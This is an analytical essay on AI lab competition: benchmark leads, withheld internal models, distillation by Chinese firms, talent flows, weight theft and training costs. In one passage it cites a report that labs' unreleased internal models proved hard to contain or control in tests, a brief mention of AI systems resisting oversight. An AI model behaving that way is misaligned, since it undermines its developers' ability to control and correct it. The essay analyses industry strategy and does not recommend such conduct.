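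OpenAI responded before the end of the month with GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 stayed ahead on the Artificial Analysis index only at its most expensive setting, and that one setting lower the leaders tied at 62. Parekh's figures also show a tie, with OpenAI and Anthropic at about 174 points each on the ECI.

A score of 174 affects the conversion of points into months because the Epoch AI trend line, extended from June, reaches only 168.6 in late November. The frontier seems to have gained 11 or 12 points in less than six months, so a six-month lead may now equal about 12 points rather than 7. Part of the difference could come from another refit of the index, and six months is a short time to infer a new trend from.

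### Saturated tests and private tests

Benchmarks that models have nearly solved can hide a lead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. A much stronger model could hardly score higher. AISI's basic hacking suite has the same problem. Mythos Preview solved all six of its longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The ECI gives such tests little weight in separating top models, so it has to rely on the few benchmarks that are still hard.

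Benchmark scores also depend on the software around the model. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models but 62.7% with the standard one, Live Science reported. That difference is larger than most gaps between leading labs' scores.

Followers may look closer than they are because they tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by researchers who run their own private benchmark, compared open-weight and closed models on nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers chose score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model reached each level the first open-weight model did. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

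The private figure could be too high. Testers often run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to most of the FrontierMath problems, which may have helped its models reach the score levels early. But the researchers suspect the gap on real work is even larger, because closed labs get more feedback from business customers. Open models show the clearest signs of tuning, so the correction probably matters less when comparing Anthropic with OpenAI or Google.

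The gap between those closed labs can still be wider on real work than on the ECI. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of paid freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, that an AI system can complete from start to finish. In July 2026, Fable 5 completed 16.1% of them, Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, according to Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*. Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5, though it was less than 4 points ahead on the ECI, or about three months. A three-month lead of that kind is already large for a customer who wants whole projects done.

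### Models that the labs have not released

The largest gap in the public record is the models that labs have not yet released. A lab's real lead is its public lead, plus the time it holds its own models back, minus the time its rival does. The two leads match if both labs wait the same time, but if the leader waits four months and the rival waits one, a public lead of three months is really six.

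There are few estimates of the delay between a lab's first internal use of a model and the public release of one as strong. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, though scaling01 notes that it may not have been the version Anthropic later described. The public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, on 9 June, about 15 weeks after staff got Mythos Preview. On 16 April, between those dates, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which scored about 5 points below Mythos Preview's estimated score. Until Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's best model was more than four months ahead of the best one it sold to everyone.

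The time between OpenAI first presenting a model and releasing it has varied. Epoch AI's data list o3 as first published on 20 December 2024 and released nearly four months later, on 16 April 2025. Counting from December, xAI took 201 days to come within 0.2 points of o3. OpenAI may therefore have had a lead of more than six months over other labs in early 2025, if the December version was as good as the released one and no rival was holding back something comparable. According to Latent Space, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 while awaiting government approval and released it only a couple of weeks later. OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so that model may never appear in a public ranking.

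The delays may be getting longer. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The companies have found these models hard to contain or control in tests, and many employees no longer believe that the strongest can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do, public scores will be a poor guide to who is ahead.

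The first premise is false on the public record. Rivals have typically matched a new leading model in about three months, and Anthropic and Google have both recovered from lags of more than six months. Whether the premise holds for internal models is unknown. According to the Axios report, Anthropic and OpenAI both have much stronger unreleased models, so the report is only weak evidence that either is far ahead of the other. It is stronger evidence that both are further ahead of labs such as xAI, Meta and Moonshot than the table suggests, unless those labs are holding back just as much.

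## How ideas and models reach rivals

Other labs have typically matched a new leading model in about three months. The second premise of the argument for dominance requires this to stop. Whether it can stop depends on how those labs caught up. They may have copied the leader or already been building the same thing.

In spring 2026, OpenAI seems to have caught up with Anthropic through its own work. It released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which only a small group of organisations could use. That is too little time to collect a rival's outputs, train on them and test the result. Keeping a model secret may therefore do little to protect a lead over a lab with similar staff and a similar number of chips. Copying matters more to labs with far fewer chips, and most public evidence about it concerns Chinese companies.

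### Papers, and proof that something works

Any competent lab can use a published method once its staff have read the paper and tested the idea, but the leading labs publish less than they used to. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. They expected new algorithms to reach rivals mostly through leaks, parallel invention and staff who change employers.

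Releasing a model shows rivals that such a model is possible, even if the lab explains nothing about it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has made a breakthrough, the others know that the effort will be worthwhile and invest heavily in repeating it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, some of them using several times less computing power for training.

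In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found the same cycle in three periods, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic. In each period, a closed lab jumped ahead, and makers of open models then worked out what it had done. The time open models took to catch up with the period's first closed model halved from each period to the next. That trend rests on only two halvings, so it is a weak basis for a forecast.

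This route has a minimum delay because a rival that understood a new method on the day of release would still have to train a model with it. Training takes perhaps three months in Epoch AI's illustration, and the leader keeps working in the meantime. The leader can also copy the methods that makers of open models publish, and a lab with ten times the chips can use them on a larger scale.

### What cheaper training does for each side

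Ideas that reach everyone make training cheaper for everyone. Pilz and colleagues express a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h gives the amount of computation that i dollars will buy and f_a gives the performance of a model trained with that much computation. Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance gets cheaper, which they call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021 almost anyone could afford to reach that accuracy, but the companies with the biggest budgets could afford something much better.

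A poorer lab's lag depends on how much less it can spend. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power but learns every new algorithm immediately. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, as Epoch AI's rates imply, the follower reaches the leader's current level in ln 10 / ln 50 = 0.59 years, or about seven months. By then the leader's effective compute has also grown tenfold, so the follower has the capabilities the leader started with but is still about seven months behind.

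The seven-month result matches the average lag that Epoch AI measured for the best Chinese models. The match is only weak evidence for the result, because uncertainty about software alone could put it anywhere from five to 12 months.

Either of the two effects can outweigh the other. If performance hits a ceiling, the leader gains nothing from further improvements and followers catch up, as happened with handwritten digits, which software has recognized with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. If the leader raises its spending faster than others can, the gap widens. OpenAI, for example, spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4.

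### Open-weight models

An open-weight release gives rivals the finished model on the day it comes out. They can run it, train it further and sell the result, but the weights alone don't include the training data or the developer's training methods.

A newcomer can get started quickly by building on an openly released model. According to The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*, the Chinese company 01.AI topped a ranking of open models in November 2023, when it was eight months old, with a system that used some technology from Meta's LLaMA. Two years later, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to roughly match the best open models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

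But the best open models are about four months behind the closed ones on Epoch AI's index. A lab that relies on them alone can't catch the leader unless the leader opens its own model. Open weights do limit the harm from losing other routes. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, programmers there switched to open systems, mostly Meta's at the time, as Tobin reports in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*.

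### How distillation works

Distillation means training a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer first collects tasks that the student does badly, such as difficult programming problems. It sends them to the teacher, usually through an API, a connection that lets software submit requests automatically, and stores the answers. It then discards the bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works. Finally, it trains the student to predict the remaining answers word by word, as it would with any other text.

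*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes a small case. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because the developer pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it as often as it likes.

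The savings can be large. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1. A student model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, so a small student can't reproduce all of the teacher's abilities.

Distillation helps a student model most when it is far behind its teacher, because it can learn from the teacher's answers to the many tasks it fails. Once the student solves nearly everything the teacher does, few such tasks remain, and even perfect imitation would only make it as good as the teacher. To surpass the teacher, it needs another source of improvement. For current models, that is mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems itself and training strengthens whatever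 led to success.

Training a model on another model's outputs, known as distillation, doesn't replace reinforcement learning. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert explains that the student model has to learn from its own attempts, and that generating them takes most of the compute. A developer at the AI company Zyphra similarly writes in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point, and that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Zyphra still uses distillation because querying a model is far cheaper and easier than hiring human experts.

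A student model can outperform its teacher if its developer keeps only the best answers, combines several teachers or adds good reinforcement learning of its own. Lambert's example is Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus. He thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent therefore went too far in saying that Chinese companies distill American models and "can never get ahead of us" (AP, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026).

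### The accusation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They described shared pools of premium subscriptions and a grey market of intermediaries, known as transfer stations, that disguise where requests come from. They also called DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million figure for training costs misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the distilled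 data.

The agencies said that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this wording is cautious, since the government could have known about the companies' actions without directing them. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the teacher models for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1 came out. Either the agencies were counting later versions of DeepSeek's models or the list contains mistakes.

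China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the charges groundless and described distillation as a normal practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

The ministry had made a more specific argument in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3. In CSET's translation of that statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry cites the extremely short interval between American and Chinese releases. The agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 for K3, which came out 37 days after Fable 5. That is too little time to train a frontier model from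 scratch, but enough to improve one that is nearly finished. The short interval is therefore a good argument that K3 isn't simply a copy of Fable 5, but only a weak argument that Moonshot didn't distill US models to build it.

### How much of the narrowed gap it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed in on American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The agencies' token counts don't settle this because they measure how much data a company took, not how much that data improved its model. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the data.

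Lambert tried to judge the effect of distillation from figures that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic had counted about 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Lambert thought DeepSeek's use was too small to matter. He estimated the other two companies' exchanges at 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training. But he doubted that distillation was crucial to these labs, or that anyone could easily express its effect in months.

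Epoch AI's essay estimates that distillation probably lets a lab manage with several times less compute, but not ten times less, though its author calls this a weak guess from patchy evidence. If "several" means three to five, and effective compute grows 50-fold a year, distillation saves a lab between three and five months. That is a large part of a lag of six or seven months, so the American official may be right that distillation matters more than any other single factor. The Chinese labs would still do most of the work of building a near-frontier model themselves.

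Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argued that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China by cutting off Chinese access to American models for distillation and research, and to American chips through smuggling and data centres abroad.

At 50-fold growth a year, a 12-month lead means 50 times as much effective compute, and a 24-month lead means 2,500 times as much. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That alone equals a lead of a little over seven months, or about a year if software improves only twofold annually. The rest would have to come from algorithms that stay private and from AI that speeds up the leaders' own research, as Anthropic expects it to. The lower end of Anthropic's 12-to-24-month range is therefore plausible, but the upper end would require these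 gains to compound a good deal. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with cheaper Chinese models and uses the paper to call for measures against distillation, tighter chip controls and government help with exporting American AI.

### Using the leader's model to build the next one

A rival can also use the leader's model to write training code, design experiments and look for errors, without training on any of its answers. The US agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. Such use is harder to spot than distillation, because code for an AI lab looks much like code for anyone else.

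The economist Parker Whitfill argues that the first lab to have AI that improves AI could still be overtaken, although people often assume its lead would be permanent. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which helps to train GPT-7, which helps to train GPT-8. A fast follower could buy access to GPT-8 and use it to build GPT-9 without having paid for any of the research behind GPT-7 and GPT-8. Whitfill concludes that the follower could end up ahead.

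To overtake OpenAI, a follower needs more than access to GPT-8, because OpenAI has the model too and has had it for longer. The follower also needs more chips or better ideas, perhaps paid for with the money it saved. Without those, it gets closer but stays behind. Even then, the argument seriously weakens the case for dominance, because a leader that sells everyone access to its best AI researcher can't use it to pull away from them.

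The leader could keep its best model for internal use and sell only a weaker one, a narrow one that is no good for AI research, or finished products. It could also cap how much each customer uses, which would work well if automated research takes thousands of copies running day and night. Or it could forbid customers from using the model for AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models, but customers who hide their identity behind transfer stations have little reason to obey.

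Partial measures have smaller drawbacks but are less effective. Google's Gemini used to show users its reasoning and now hides it, which Lambert thinks was probably a response to distillation. Distillers responded to such moves by prompting models to reconstruct the reasoning behind answers they had already given. The US agencies recommend that companies quietly alter the answers they give suspected distillers or, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes, send those users' requests to weaker models without telling them. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

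### What withholding costs

A lab that holds back its newest model can keep selling the previous one, so it loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. The amount depends on how far behind its rivals are. A lab that is six months ahead can wait four months and still sell the best model on the market, but if it is only two months ahead, the same wait means its customers can get something better elsewhere.

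Anthropic was in roughly that position with Mythos Preview. For 47 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic had nothing as strong on general sale. Nobody outside the company knows what this cost, but Anthropic's commitments to buy compute are about eleven times its annual revenue, so it can't give up sales for long. In February, Lambert thought no leading lab would risk withdrawing its API any time soon. The November debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future models internal concerned safety rather than copying.

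If a lab does withhold a model, the delay adds to the time rivals need to copy it. Suppose a follower needs four months to reproduce what it can learn from a released model. If the leader releases each model four months after finishing it, the follower is eight months behind the leader's internal frontier, and distillation can't reduce that gap to less than four months.

### Theft

Withholding a model doesn't stop theft, and it makes theft more worthwhile because rivals have no other way to access the model. A thief who copies the weights immediately has the leader's model, with the benefit of all the training that went into it. The thief can run it without usage limits and distill from its full internal predictions, which an API doesn't reveal. But the thief doesn't get the next model, so the lag drops to the age of the stolen model and then grows again, unless the thief can build on that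 model or steal its successor.

Stolen methods take longer to become useful than stolen weights, because the thief still has to train a model, but they remain useful for later models. In 2024, US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Pilz and colleagues expect competitors and governments to try to steal model weights as well.

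### When copying keeps a follower close

We can compare these possibilities using Gan's example of a follower six months behind. The lag stops changing when copying and the follower's own research together match the leader's pace. This happens at a lag of (1 − s)/δ months, where s is the follower's own research as a share of the leader's pace (here about a fifth) and δ, as before, is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Gan's numbers give 0.8/0.133, or six months, and the lag stays there as long as s and δ stay the same.

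Doubling the speed of copying cuts the six-month lag to three months, and raising the follower's own research to half the leader's pace cuts it to just under four. If research on both sides doubles in speed and copying still closes 13% of the gap each month, the lag remains six months but the capability gap doubles.

If all copying stopped, the follower would fall another 0.8 months behind each month and would be nearly 16 months behind after a year. That is well within Anthropic's range, but a gap that large would be hard to produce. The leader would have to keep its best models internal, protect the weights, stay silent about its methods and conceal which approaches had worked. Its rivals would also have to depend on copying, and judging by GPT-5.5, OpenAI does not.

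Copying can also fail without any secrecy if the follower falls too far behind to use what it gets. Gan's formula assumes that a wider gap always speeds up copying because there is more to copy. But a student model that is too small learns little from a very strong teacher, and a lab without enough chips can't repeat a leader's training run even with the full recipe. The second premise is therefore currently false for released models. It could become true for models that a lab keeps to itself, if its rivals can't build them independently.

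## Whether talent keeps a lead or spreads it

Researchers who move between labs can widen a lead or narrow it. Good researchers want to be where the most advanced work is, so a leader can recruit them from its rivals, which speeds up the leader and slows down the rivals. But researchers who leave the leader take their know-how with them and help their new employer catch up, even if the leader keeps its best model internal and publishes nothing.

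Gan's formula for a stable lag, (1 − s)/δ, can be used to roughly compare the two effects. The follower in the first case is six months behind, with its own research running at a fifth of the leader's pace (s = 0.2) and copying that closes 13% of the gap each month (δ). If the leader hired away enough people to halve the follower's own research, the lag would settle at just under seven months. Copying would have to speed up by only an eighth to cancel that. For a rival that does most of its own research (s = 0.8), halving that research would triple the lag from 1.5 months to 4.5. Recruiting therefore does the most damage to the leader's closest rivals, while departing staff are most useful to labs that rely on copying.

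### Know-how that isn't in the papers

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for knowledge that people can use but can't fully put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins found an example in the early 1970s among British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser.

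Training a frontier model takes a lot of this knowledge. Before a large run, engineers train a series of small models and extrapolate from them, a method described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). A paper can include the resulting curve, but readers can't easily learn from it which improvements will disappear at a larger scale. Staff mostly learn that by watching it happen. During the run, the model's error may suddenly jump after weeks of steady decline, possibly because of corrupted text, a faulty chip or a number too large for its storage format. An engineer who has seen the problem before may know whether to wait, skip some data or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Until the problem is fixed, thousands of expensive chips sit idle or keep training a worsening model. Reinforcement learning is even harder to keep stable, and Meta calls it "notoriously prone to instability" at large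 scale.

Knowing which experiments failed is valuable too. If a lab tests 50 ideas and keeps three, a paper will describe the three at most, but a researcher who changes jobs can tell the new employer to skip the other 47. Authors leave out failures because readers want successes, and they leave out details of their code and hardware because they don't always know which ones mattered. Increasingly, their employers also won't let them publish.

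Labs like to hire colleagues together partly because no single person knows everything. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic, and Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, two contributors to Gemini, soon followed. The same month Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI. Love, Mascarenhas and Metz report in *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic* that Shazeer had been working on a new model architecture with promising results. Google gave computing power from one of his projects to a team in London shortly before he announced his move. OpenAI has now hired someone who knows why the design looked promising, although Google keeps the code.

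### Where researchers go

Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Anthropic hired 22 for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta three. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. Of the people who left DeepMind in the latest 12 months, 60% went to three rivals: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

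These ratios partly measure growth, since a company that hires fast will have a high ratio even if many people leave. Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at about 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. Combined with the ratios, those rates imply that even Anthropic, the lab best at keeping people, loses roughly 7% of the staff it starts a year with, while OpenAI loses roughly 21%. These estimates are crude because the growth rates are averages over several years.

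DeepMind's position is also less bad than it looks, because it gains more language-model and multimodal specialists than it loses. Zeki describes a net loss because these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. But DeepMind has two joiners for every leaver, so about 31 of these specialists arrive for every 19 who go. Its bigger problem is that some of those who left were running the work.

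People were moving to Anthropic before it had the best model. Fortune (2025) cites a report by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to one. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index at the time, so capability can't have been the main attraction. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) lists other attractions, including access to computing power, influence over what gets built and shares in a company that is about to go public. The inflow may have helped Anthropic take first place a year later, but OpenAI still matched Mythos Preview in 16 days.

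A lab that stops publishing to protect its lead may lose researchers who care about publishing, and they can take the unpublished results with them. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and Zeki's founder told Nolan that DeepMind's staff flows worsened as it tightened its publication rules. Large cash offers from rivals and low morale also played a part, so the embargo's effect is unclear.

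Chinese labs have similar turnover. Nearly 70 specialists left the team behind ByteDance's main models in the past year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). But Chinese startups aren't competing with the American labs for the same people, according to Fortune (2026). Job changes therefore narrow the gaps between labs within each country more than the gap between the two countries. This may partly explain why American labs match one another in about three months, while the best Chinese model has trailed by an average of seven months. Access to chips probably explains more of the difference.

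### Pay, contracts and visas

Bidding for researchers has concentrated talent in a handful of rich companies rather than in one. *Life After Llama* recounts that Meta offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars during its 2025 hiring spree. Top annual pay in China is about $2.8 million. Few startups can match Meta's offers. Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival* reports that Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025 but had lost 13 of its original 42 staff a little over a year after it started. Meta hired seven people from the company. Several left soon after their first shares vested, which typically happens after 12 months.

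California, where most of the leading American labs have their main offices, makes it easy for researchers to move between labs. Since 1872 the state has refused to enforce non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor for a set period. British courts enforce reasonable ones, and London-based DeepMind has used clauses of six to 12 months, according to Fortune. After a researcher sits out a year, the secrets they bring are a year old, and the field's software may have become ten times as efficient in that time. Skill at running and repairing large training jobs goes out of date more slowly.

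Californian employers can still sue over trade secrets. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates, Axios reports. If the allegation is true, know-how can spread through job interviews, before anyone changes employer.

Recent US visa restrictions probably help rich labs against poor ones without doing much to separate the rich labs from one another. The Trump administration requires a $100,000 payment for certain foreign workers on the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled staff. Caldwell (2026), in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year*, reports that the rule now runs to September 2027, although a federal judge struck down the guidance for it in June and the government is appealing. In October the administration also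 suspended a common route to permanent residency for Microsoft, Adobe and six IT firms, according to The Korea Times' *US suspends Microsoft, major IT firms from key green card program* (2026). None of the four leading labs is on that list, and National Law Review's *DOL PERM Suspension* notes that other routes remain open, including the one for people of extraordinary ability. The visa payment is only one two-thousandth of a researcher's $200 million package, but it matters much more to a startup hiring a recent graduate.

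### Meta's rebuilt team

Meta is a good test of whether a lab can catch up by spending, because it already had plenty of money and chips when it fell behind. Llama 4 Maverick, its best model of April 2025, scored only 18 on the Artificial Analysis index. That year Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a reorganised AI unit (Fortune, 2026). In April 2026 the unit released Muse Spark, which scored 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). The leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored 57. Part of Meta's gain came from reasoning before answering, which Llama 4 didn't do but every leading lab's models did by then.

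Meta says it spent nine months rebuilding its model architecture, training procedure and data selection, and can now match its earlier model Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Epoch AI thinks the whole field gains about that much in a year, so Meta probably caught up with other labs' methods without finding anything they lacked.

On Epoch AI's index, Muse Spark cut Meta's lag from 19 months to five. That drop overstates what the rebuild achieved, because the lag had grown by a month every month while Meta released nothing. Meta was about ten months behind when the rebuild began, so it reduced its lag by about five months in nine months of work. At that rate, making up six months would take nearly 11 months.

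Meta has since come closer. On 2 September, a day after the date of Epoch AI's seven-month figure, it released Muse Spark 1.3. The strongest version, available only to partners, scored 62 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), level with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 12 weeks earlier. Meta took about as long to match a leading model as the other top labs usually do, though Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 had already reached 66. In October Meta followed with a larger model, which it trained at a new gigawatt-scale data centre, according to its *Muse Wonder* (2026).

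It's hard to say how much of this recovery came from the people Meta hired. The company also bought more chips, gained access to Scale's expertise in data and could study what rivals had published. But money and chips hadn't been enough in April 2025, so the new staff and their methods are the most likely explanation. Several of the most prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, but they may already have passed on much of what they knew.

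### xAI's late start

xAI began with know-how from other labs. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 with 11 others, many of them from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI, and it later hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. In 2025 its Grok 4 almost matched OpenAI's o3. In September 2026, Grok 4.6 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and the public version of Muse Spark 1.3 at 61 on the Artificial Analysis index. Yet no xAI model led Epoch AI's index at any time between January 2025 and 1 September 2026.

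xAI seems to have survived the loss of its founders. TensorFeed, a small news site, reported that all 11 had left by April 2026, five months before Grok 4.6's result. If the report is right, other staff had learned enough from the founders, or xAI had hired enough replacements, for the company to stay close.

Early in 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five American labs on several inputs. It ranked xAI second in compute and last in talent, and Anthropic last in compute and first in talent, and predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of the year. Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch AI's index in late November, so the forecast was about right. This is some evidence that talent matters more than chips among labs that have plenty of both. But people tend to judge a lab's talent by its models, so the forecast may partly have used the quality of existing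 models to predict the quality of later ones.

Spending therefore brought Meta and xAI close to the frontier, but neither has taken the lead. They were also catching up while the frontier advanced at a fairly steady pace, and they could hire people who knew how the leading labs worked. In a takeoff that lasted a year, a nine-month rebuild would finish too late to help much.

### When AI systems do the research

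Hiring can spread know-how only while people have it. In his 2025 exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo argued that a country a few months ahead in an intelligence explosion would leak far less than labs do today. Once AI systems do the research, he argued, no person would know the important secrets, and there would be no human spies because nobody can plant an employee in a workforce of AIs. He also thought it would be much easier to stop those AIs from leaking than to stop an industry of people. Davidson agreed that spying would fall sharply but doubted that it accounts for much diffusion now. He suspected that OpenAI had spread more know-how by selling o1 and publishing about it than spying had.

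Kokotajlo's argument holds only if AI research is almost completely automated. Until then, some people still choose what the AIs work on, divide up the chips and read the results, so they know which approaches succeeded. Senior people like these do leave. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 to launch a startup with three colleagues, two months after Shazeer went to OpenAI. Someone who directs automated research might not be able to repair a training run by hand, but a rival whose AIs are good at research would only need a new hire to tell it what to try. When research is partly automated, fewer people could leak secrets, but each might reveal more.

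Automation may at first lead more researchers to change jobs. Axios reports that some expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over their work, which gives them a reason to sell their expertise now. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left the company in July 2026 and is reportedly rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

When people no longer hold a lab's know-how, it is still in the weights of the research model and in the files where the AIs record their experiments. A departing employee takes a fraction of a lab's know-how, but a thief who copied the weights and files could take nearly all of it and run as many copies of the model as their chips allowed. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal a frontier model's weights, and *AI 2027* includes such a theft.

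Automation would thus replace many small leaks with the risk of one large one. Suppose departing staff shorten a leader's lead by two months every year. A one-in-three chance each year of a theft that wipes out a six-month lead has the same average effect, but in two years out of three the leader loses nothing. That supports the case for dominance, because a leader may need only one long enough period without theft to secure its position.

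## What it costs to stay at the frontier and how many can pay

A rival with the ideas and staff to match the leader may still lack the money. The fourth premise of the argument for dominance is that followers cannot, or will not, pay to stay at the frontier. People discussing this premise often lump together very different costs. A final training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a large data centre costs tens of billions, and Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to its suppliers.

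### From one training run to a data centre

The final training run, which produces the model that customers use, is the smallest of these costs. Dror Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*, which runs to July 2026, puts the most expensive known run at about ten times the cost of GPT-4's. That is roughly a doubling every year, a little slower than the 2.4-fold annual growth Epoch AI found in an older study going back to 2016. Labs have disclosed little about their largest recent runs, so the most expensive one may have cost more.

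Labs use most of their research computing to test ideas on small models, generate training data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that the final runs of its released models accounted for only 9.6% of it. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

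For each dollar of final training, OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other research computing. A follower that already knows what works could in theory skip much of that. MiniMax's $3.40 per dollar fits this idea, but Z.ai spent about $7. Much of MiniMax's training cost also came from a video model. Without it, final training falls to about 12% of MiniMax's research computing spending, or roughly $7 of other computing per dollar. Three companies are too few to show how much followers save.

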